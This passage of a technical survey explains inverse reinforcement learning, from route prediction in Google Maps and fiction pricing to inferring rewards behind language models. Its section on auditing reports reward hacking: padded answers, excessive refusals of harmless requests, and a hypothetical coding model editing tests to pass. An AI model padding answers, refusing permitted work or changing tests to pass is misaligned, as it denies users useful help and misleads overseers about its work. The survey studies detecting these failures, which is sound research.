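If the limits are also 1/3, only the true reward fits. The three losses add up to 1 plus the total size of any negative values, while the limits add up to 1, so no value can be negative. No value can exceed 1/3, so all three equal 1/3. The observer learns to do all three errands right, although nobody demonstrated doing so.

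The result is sensitive to the limits. No reward fits if they are 0.3, while at 0.6 the values −0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 also fit, and these values favour getting the first errand wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance.

They proved that if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a small limit, every reward in the set nearly fits an optimal demonstrator. The same holds if every badly wrong reward would push some demonstrator over its limit, as in the errands example. Their own scaling makes all rewards nonnegative with a sum of 1, which still allows a constant reward. To avoid choosing it, they pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as a random policy.

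They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
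| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In another test, Kim and colleagues trained a scoring model, based on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rate sequences of tool calls. It learned from up to five demonstrators, each of which used only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, it scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than chance.

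These tests are difficult for maximum entropy because it treats common actions as good. When each demonstrator knows only one shortcut or tool, most demonstrators handle any given shortcut or tool incorrectly, so the most common action is wrong.

### How quickly more demonstrations help

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a soft-optimal expert, the fit improves faster with more demonstrations than earlier theory guaranteed. The paper assumes a fixed number of steps, a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. With N demonstrations, earlier bounds on the excess error of the fit shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The new bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate. No method can improve on this rate, apart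 from logarithmic factors, when outcomes are certain and the model is correct.

This is because the loss function is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a small error in the weights causes a much smaller error in the fit. In the two-state example, suppose the only unknown is how much more the office is worth than home, and the true difference is 1. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.25 after 100 observed choices and about 0.025 after 10,000. Over the same range, the divergence between the fitted and true choice probabilities falls from about 0.005 to about 0.00005 per choice.

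The bound doesn't require the expert to visit every state. It also holds when the behavioural model is wrong, but the estimated weights then approach the best-fitting ones, which may not be the expert's. The measure of error in the weights ignores changes that leave behaviour the same, such as adding a constant to every reward, so the faster rate doesn't reduce that ambiguity.

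## Large-scale use: routes and paid fiction, 2023 to 2026

More demonstrations cannot remove the ambiguity in the reward, and two recent projects with large data sets dealt with it differently. Google used a learned reward mainly to suggest routes on roads where it had already recorded people's choices, so many different rewards would have given the same suggestions. Three marketing researchers wanted to predict how readers of serialised fiction would respond to new pricing policies, so they had to add an assumption about how much a reader values stopping.

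### A reward for every road

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues treat each road segment as a state and each permitted move to a connecting segment as an action. Their graph has 200 million states, more than 600 times as many as the network in the Pittsburgh taxi study. The features include distance, surface, speed limit and a travel time predicted from past traffic.

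Each destination creates a different planning problem because the trip ends there, but the reward for using a road stays the same. One set of rewards therefore serves every trip, whereas a table of policies would need separate entries for each destination. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google computes all the rewards in advance and stores them. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward.

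Learning the rewards is much slower because maximum-entropy IRL must solve the planning problem again at every update. The researchers split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged segments that offer only one way onward and split junctions with unusually many exits. These two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the routes.

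### Planning carefully for ten steps

Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, saves more time by modelling only the next few choices in detail. For each recorded trip, it does the following:

1. Use a shortest-path search to find the best total reward from every segment to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, apply the soft Bellman equation H times.
3. From each point on the recorded route, predict H steps with the resulting softmax policy, then assume that the driver follows the best route to the destination.
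4. Compare the predicted segments with the recorded ones and adjust the reward.

The horizon H connects three older methods. With H = 0 and the margin included in the reward, the algorithm becomes maximum margin planning. With H = 1, it uses Ramachandran and Amir's behavioural model, and with no limit on H, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, the algorithm predicts that half the drivers take the shared road if H = 1 and two thirds if H = 2. If the two routes separate only after 20 junctions, the algorithm counts them as one route when H = 10. This avoids giving extra weight to routes that differ only in their last 50 metres.

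Larger values of H need more computation. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest it may also describe drivers better, if they compare nearby options carefully and only estimate the rest of the trip. A finite horizon also avoids the infinite sums that loops can cause.

### What improved by 16 to 24%

The training data contained 110 million trips, and the researchers kept another 10 million for testing. All came from people using Google Maps navigation during the same two weeks. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

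The 16 to 24% is a relative increase in the share of trips for which the suggested route exactly matches the one the person took. The baseline is a hand-tuned method that starts from the fastest route and adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide, an increase of about 16%, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, an increase of about 24%. Barnes calls both figures global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from nine test cities because worldwide data were not available.

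An exact match is a strict test because one different turn counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear on either. For driving worldwide, this rose from 69.1% to 72.1%. Neither measures whether the new routes were better for drivers. Someone following directions may also take a road because the app suggested it, which would probably favour the existing baseline.

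The nine test cities show where the improvement came from. The parameter counts are for the whole world.

| How the route is chosen | Parameters | Drives matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Learned neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Baseline plus a learned correction for each link | 360 million | 49.3% |
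| Neural network plus a correction for each link | 360 million | 50.3% |

A link is a permitted move from one segment to the next. Most of the gain came from giving every link its own correction. Learning general preferences about features such as distance and surface contributed much less.

The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. With the largest reward model, maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1% of drives and the new algorithm matched 50.3%. The researchers call this difference and a similar one for two-wheelers statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They consider these values conservative because the algorithms were tested on the same trips.

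The match rate also depends only on which route ranks first. The link corrections without the neural network matched more drives than the weighted sum did, but they gave the recorded routes far lower probabilities. Their average negative log-likelihood was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the weighted sum.

### When the roads change

The paper acknowledges in a footnote that different rewards can produce the same routes. This ambiguity does little harm on the existing network. Without discounting, potential shaping changes the total reward of every route between the same two points by the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

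A road closure removes some routes and leaves the total reward of the others unchanged, so shaping is still harmless. But it does test whether the reward ranks the remaining routes correctly. If everyone drives from home to the office on the main road, those trips reveal little about which of two detours is better. Other people's trips can help, because a detour for one driver is often the best route for another. But diverted traffic may slow the detours, which the model would miss because it uses fixed travel times based on past traffic.

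In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because of a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the algorithm learned a large positive correction for it. This correction compensates for an error in the map and is not evidence that drivers like passing gates. If the gate closed permanently, the correction would still favour that road until someone updated the map or retrained the model. A similar correction in Syracuse applies to a road that closes occasionally. The learned reward is the same every day, so the app needs separate information about closures.

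Predicting routes is harder when a new road opens. Suppose drivers always use two segments of a lane in sequence, and together the segments need a correction equivalent to 10 minutes of driving. The algorithm penalises the total size of the corrections, so splitting them as 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10 incurs the same penalty. All three splits produce the same routes today. If a side road opens between the two segments, drivers joining there will use only the second segment, and the three rewards will lead to different predictions. The side road itself would have no correction until people had driven on it.

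The neural network could still score a new road from its features, but those preferences also vary from place to place. Each region's model performed worse in other regions than in its own. The researchers had no results for walking or cycling, where the weights on speed limits and hills would presumably differ.

### Reading, waiting and leaving

In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (2026), Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. Lee's *Selected Abstracts* describes the data as 15 months of detailed reading and payment records. Readers can pay for the next episode, wait to read it for free or stop reading the series. The researchers wanted to know how readers would respond if the platform changed its prices or waiting times.

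They used adversarial IRL with neural networks that take the chapter text as part of the state. The original version of the method can separate the reward from the future value only if the reward depends on the state alone. That assumption doesn't suit readers, since paying for an episode and waiting for it give different rewards in the same state. As Rawat and Rust explain, the researchers therefore used leaving as an anchor action, setting its immediate reward to zero and assuming that it leads to a final state whose potential is also zero.

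The anchor equation then has no future term, and with a temperature of 1 the potential h is simply

h(s) = −log π(leave | s)

The probability of leaving therefore determines the value of being at that point in the story. If the next episode is s′, the reward for reading on is

g(s, read) = log π(read | s) + h(s) − γh(s′)

Suppose 20% of readers leave at one episode and 10% at the next. The values of the two episodes are then 1.61 and 2.30. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading on from the first episode is −0.22 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69. This reward is negative, so readers continue for the sake of later episodes. Fitting the same 80% continuation rate with a model that ignored the future would give a reward of 1.39, which would suggest that readers enjoy this step.

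Readers also differ in their willingness to pay. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the guide to an open-source version of the method, sets out how it finds types of reader:

1. For each reader, estimate the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the reader's choices.
2. Run adversarial IRL for each type, giving more weight to readers who probably belong to it and keeping both anchors at zero.
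3. Repeat until the types and their policies settle.

Lee and his colleagues found two main types, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", which accounted for most of the reading and nearly all purchases.

### Predictions for new prices

The model predicts that free access can increase later purchases by readers willing to pay a lot, because it helps them get through weaker episodes. The recommended policy is to charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free, which the model predicts would raise revenue while keeping people reading. It also predicts that changing waiting times can shift readers towards paying.

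These recommendations depend on fairly precise forecasts. Suppose a weak episode and the ten after it cost 1 each. If 80% of readers buy the weak episode and 90% of those remaining buy each later one, the platform earns an average of 5.49 per reader. If the weak episode becomes free and nothing else changes, the platform earns more only if at least 94% of readers continue through it. Free access would therefore be the better choice at a forecast of 95%, but not at 92%.

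The forecasts also assume that readers know what to expect. Adversarial IRL uses the episodes that actually came next, so it doesn't need a separate model of readers' beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and they doubt this always holds. A new policy could also change those beliefs. For example, if the platform charges only for its best episodes, readers may learn to treat a price as a sign of quality.

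### If leaving isn't worth zero

Setting the reward for leaving to zero is harmless if its true value is the same throughout the story and the new policy doesn't change when the story ends. It can cause problems if the value varies, for example if leaving at a cliffhanger is worse than leaving after the plot has resolved.

Suppose an episode ends on a cliffhanger and the next becomes free in a week. The reader can wait or leave for good. Leaving is worth −2 now and 0 once the next episode has unlocked. A week of waiting is worth −1, and reaching the unlocked episode is worth 1. With γ = 0.9 per week, waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 in total. This is 1.9 more than leaving now, so 87% of readers wait.

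An analyst who assumes that leaving is worth 0 must give waiting a total value of 1.9. The next episode contributes only 0.9 of that, so the analyst concludes that a week of waiting is worth 1, and readers who dislike waiting appear to enjoy it. The table shows how many readers would choose to wait at the start under three policies.

| Policy | Actual share who wait | Analyst's prediction |
|---|---|---|
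| One-week wait | 87% | 87% |
| One-week wait, with a gift worth 0.5 for waiting | 92% | 92% |
| Two-week wait, with the option to leave after one | 74% | 94% |

The gift adds the same amount to the true and recovered rewards for waiting, so the prediction is correct. A price cut works the same way if it doesn't affect the value of leaving or what happens next. A longer wait changes what follows the reader's choice, so the analyst mispredicts even the direction of the effect. Predictions about prices are therefore less vulnerable to this error than predictions about waiting times.

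A policy that changes the value of leaving would undermine both kinds of prediction. According to econirl's *Counterfactuals*, forecasts make sense only if the two anchors stay fixed under the new policy. They might not if, for example, a rival platform responded by cutting its prices. Leaving must also be permanent, but a reader who stops opening the app may just be taking a break.

Changes to transitions (what follows an action) are difficult to handle even when the anchors are correct. The econirl developers tested their version on simulated readers with known rewards. The largest regret was 0.119 when they changed the transitions, compared with 0.015 when they changed the rewards and 0.007 when they removed an action.

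Real changes to waiting times provide more direct evidence. In a separate study in *Selected Abstracts*, Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir compared the effects of different cuts in waiting time across 10,000 series and more than a million users of a US fiction platform. Shorter waits substantially increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, though less so in series with strong cliffhangers. These results don't depend on an assumption about what leaving is worth, so researchers could compare a model's forecasts with them.

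## Inferring rewards from and for language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers train language models partly on demonstrations (good answers to sample prompts) and partly on rewards. Researchers have used IRL to learn more from the demonstrations and to infer what reward a trained model optimizes. They can check an inferred reward by training a model on a known one and trying to recover it, which is impossible with people such as taxi drivers.

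### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, treat this as an MDP with no discounting, in which the model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the state gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic and known.

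Each state contains the whole text so far, so only one path leads to it. Suppose a model answers a question with "the office" 40% of the time, "the café" 40% and "home" 20%, and each word is one token. A soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 would give exactly these answers under any of the following rewards:

| Token | Log-policy reward | Reward only for the last word | Bonus for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
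| "the" | −0.22 | 0 | 5 |
| "office" after "the" | −0.69 | −0.92 | −5.92 |
| "café" after "the" | −0.69 | −0.92 | −5.92 |
| "home" | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The total reward for each complete answer is the same in every column. Behaviour determines these totals, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how they divide among the tokens. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't settle the division, because each state already includes the token just written.

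The effects of tokens stay fixed, so transfer here mostly means new prompts or new limits on the answers. Suppose a filter blocks "café". Under all three rewards, a soft-optimal agent would plan around the filter and answer "the office" two thirds of the time and "home" one third. An ordinary language model with no information about the filter would still start with "the" 80% of the time and then have to continue with "office", so it would answer "the office" 80% of the time. A reward can therefore fit all of a model's answers and still mispredict how the model responds to a simple change, because the model doesn't plan again.

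### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained language model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, token by token, which is behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues proved that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, which learns action values and then computes a reward from them.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and applies a softmax to get probabilities. Treat the logits as Q, and let V(s) be the log-sum-exp of Q over tokens. Without a penalty on the size of the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the average over demonstrations of

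Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in each term gives

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σₜ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

The value after the last token is zero, so the second sum equals V(s₀) and cancels the final term. Q − V is the log probability of the token, which leaves Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ). This is the quantity that fine-tuning maximises. ∎

The implied reward for each token is Q(s, a) − V(s′), which can also be written as

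r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning learns a token-level reward as well as a policy. But their proof leaves out the penalty, which is the only part of IQ-Learn that distinguishes between shaped versions of a reward. The demonstrations therefore provide evidence about the probabilities but not about V.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. Their proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward and a learner that matches the expert exactly at the solution. Under these assumptions, the "correct" reward is whichever one has the smallest penalty, such as zero everywhere, regardless of what the expert does. The bound therefore doesn't show that the recovered reward is the expert's.

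### Choosing a baseline

The practical proposal is to continue training the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, using rewards computed from its own probabilities. Li and colleagues remove V by shaping, which leaves log π(a | s) as the reward. Log probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and training favours short answers. To counter this, they subtract the log probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

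r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Unlike shaping, this subtraction can change which answer is best. Suppose the final model gives one answer a probability of 30% and another 10%, while the checkpoint gave them 30% and 5%. The first answer has the higher log probability. But the new reward is 0 for the first answer and log 2, or 0.69, for the second, because only the second became more likely. Training on r̂ continues whatever change the second half of fine-tuning made, which helps if that change was an improvement.

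In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to use 2.2 times the hourly rate instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, and most other tokens' rewards changed little. This single case suggests that the differences in probability can locate an error.

They tested the method on four pretrained models with 100,000 prompts and answers. GPT-4o compared the results with those of the fine-tuned models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

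| Model | Win rate over fine-tuning | Win rate without the checkpoint | MT-Bench, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 46.4% | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 44.9% | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 40.3% | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 48.1% | 5.32 | 5.54 |

Without the checkpoint, the extra training made every model worse on Arena-Hard. Putting V back into the reward lowered Mistral's win rate from 60.7% to 51.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in V, which the demonstrations don't determine. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer reduced Mistral's win rate to 49.8% but Gemma's only to 58.0%. How the reward is divided among tokens can affect how well training finds the best answers, even though it doesn't change which answers are best.

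These experiments measure output quality. There was no known reward to compare with r̂, and a better score from GPT-4o does not show that the demonstrators were pursuing r̂.

### Learning a separate reward

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, survey methods that train a reward model and a policy together from demonstrations. These methods assume that the expert maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, this gives

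π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any constant for each prompt. With β = 1 and the halfway checkpoint as the reference, this is Li and colleagues' reward for a complete answer, apart from the constant.

The algorithm trains the reward model to score demonstrated answers above the language model's own. It then trains the language model on the new reward, penalising departures from the reference model, and repeats both steps. This resembles guided cost learning, with a language model in place of the robot's controller.

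Zeng and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B that others had already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. With SPIN, which trains the model to favour demonstrations over its own answers without a separate reward, the score was 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. The reward model also chose the preferred answer in labelled pairs more often than rewards computed from the fine-tuned model's or SPIN's probabilities. This tests the reward more directly, because the labels did not come from the demonstrations.

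According to the survey, IRL generalises better than fine-tuning because it suffers less from covariate shift. But the survey also cites a theoretical result that cloning need not get worse with longer tasks if the fit is exact, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Some of the gain may come from generating new answers during training, though this isn't always necessary. In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and other researchers applied IRL to fixed sets of demonstrations. Wulfmeier had introduced neural-network rewards for maximum-entropy IRL in 2015. Zeng and colleagues say the 2024 work produced both a reward and a policy, and kept answers varied while maintaining performance.

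### Recovering a toxicity reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train a language model to score highly on it. An outside auditor usually sees only the language model. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could recover the reward. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward.

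They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the originals. They used a maximum-margin method to learn a weighted sum of the language model's internal features that scored the non-toxic text higher. The method penalised wrongly ordered pairs more heavily, as Ng and Russell's did.

The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.15% of sentences labelled as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, slightly better than the original classifier. This shows that the rewards detect toxicity, but not that they match the original classifier, since a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes. The choice of pairs also determined in advance which property the method would look for.

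Training new models on the recovered rewards gave these rates of toxic output:

| Model | Before RLHF | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

Neither reward changed the larger model much, so the smaller one provides better evidence. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right only about half the time, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%.

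Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because users can choose the reward that suits their needs. But the rewards differ because training stopped at different points, so the differences are not evidence of different human preferences.

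### When a narrow posterior misleads

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They treated each completion of about 20 tokens as one action, so they did not have to divide the reward among tokens. Their models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. A toxicity classifier again provided the known reward, and a second test used a reward model for helpfulness.

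Bou and colleagues modelled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, with a normal prior on the weights. For the likelihood, they assumed that the trained model's completion would usually score higher than the original model's. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured ambiguity by the volume of the posterior, which shrank every round.

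When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on the first round's reward, it avoided toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself or stopping abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did. On the helpfulness test, the recovered reward gave the higher score to the trained model's completion about 73% of the time for both the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

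The reported volume can keep falling while the reward stays ambiguous, because the method approximates the posterior as if the weights were independent. Suppose two features, insults and swearing, always change by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of their weights and can't show whether the model avoids insults, swearing or both. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the likelihood is roughly normal, the method can report a variance of 0.01 for each when the correct value is about 0.50.

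This would matter for a new prompt that invites insults without swearing. Bou and colleagues report that the method's uncertainty rises on unusual inputs, with a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and the distance from the training data. This is largely because the reward is a weighted sum, whose variance automatically grows as the features move away from their averages. The variance can flag text with unusual features, but the method may still assign unjustifiably precise weights to two features that always moved together in training.

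### Looking for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. For example, a language model may pad its answers because its reward model scores longer answers higher. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to detect reward hacking by reconstructing the reward that explains how a model changed during RLHF.

For each prompt, their method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the original. A neural network learns to pick out the trained model's answer. With unlimited data, its best score for an answer is

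log( π_trained(y | x) / π_original(y | x) ) + c(x)

If RLHF reached the best policy for a reward R with a penalty β on departures from the original model, the log of the ratio between the trained and original models' probabilities of answer y to prompt x equals R(x, y)/β + c(x). Under the ambiguity results, an auditor can therefore recover the reward for complete answers up to scale and a constant for each prompt, but can't compare rewards across prompts. Real training may also stop before it reaches the optimum.

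Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and agreed with 84 to 88% of their pairwise judgements. Comparing answers to the same prompt is a fair test of the method, but a correlation across prompts also depends on each prompt's constant, which the demonstrations don't determine.

They then trained new policies on the recovered rewards, using the same starting model and settings. GPT-4 preferred the new policies to the original RLHF models 46 to 49% of the time, so the outputs were nearly indistinguishable. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward, did slightly better, averaging 49.6% against 48.1%. Copying the behaviour therefore didn't require a separate reward, but having one gave the researchers something to inspect.

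Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into a small number of active features, to divide the reward into contributions from each feature. They flagged features whose contributions were unusually large on known examples of hacking. They found 22 for padded answers, including repetition and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive refusals. The flagged features' total contribution separated hacked from normal answers with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward models that the policies had exploited scored 0.68 to 0.72.

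Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This result is stronger evidence than a match on old outputs, because changing part of the inferred reward changed behaviour in the expected direction.

The diagnosis still needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a known type of hacking, so it may miss types nobody has anticipated. The constants c(x) can also distort the diagnosis. If most of the hacked examples concern medicine, a feature that only detects medical prompts could look suspicious, even though it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt and so cannot affect which answer the model prefers.

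Ordinary behaviour may also fail to distinguish between two rewards. Suppose a coding model can't edit the tests and always writes correct code. A reward for correct code and a reward for passing the tests both fit this behaviour. They lead to different predictions only if the model gains permission to edit the tests. Auditors can give it that permission and observe it again. Even then, they need assumptions about how well the model plans before they can treat a failure as evidence about its reward.

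### Rewards as readable programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use language models to infer rewards for other agents, and write the rewards as Python programs that people can read. The method works as follows:

1. A language model sees expert and random behaviour, and writes programs intended to give the expert's states higher rewards.
2. It revises the programs using examples that they score badly, and the best programs survive to the next round.
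3. If needed, a new agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour becomes further material for revision.

They tested the method on BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions, such as to go to a ball or open a door. The table shows how often newly trained agents completed the task. GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task, while GAIL used 2,000.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
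|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Part of the difference may come from the inputs, because GRACE's programs read a table of objects and colours, while GAIL's reward model had to interpret images. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many joints, GRACE's agents scored at most 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations.

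The BabyAI test measures success at the actual task and requires some generalisation to new layouts, though the effects of actions stay the same. Eight demonstrations cannot rule out every other reward, so the language model chooses among those that remain using what it has learned about the tasks people set. In the multi-task version, the program also takes the instruction as input. The model's prior can still be wrong, as on the two-door task, where GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors until further examples corrected it.

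A reward can separate expert states from other states and still encourage the wrong behaviour. One BabyAI program gives 100 when the agent faces the target and otherwise gives 1/(1 + d) per step, where d is the number of squares to the target. Success ends the episode, so an agent already beside the target would earn 100 by turning to face it at once, but 149.5 by waiting there for 99 steps first (ignoring discounting). Using a potential-based bonus for distance instead would remove the incentive to wait. A test that counts only whether the agent eventually succeeds would not reveal the problem.

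Another program, which scores an agent on setting a timer on an Android phone, gives the full reward for entering the right digits even if the timer hasn't started. If it can't find a duration in the instruction, it assumes one minute. A user who reads the code can find and correct both rules before an agent trains on the program.
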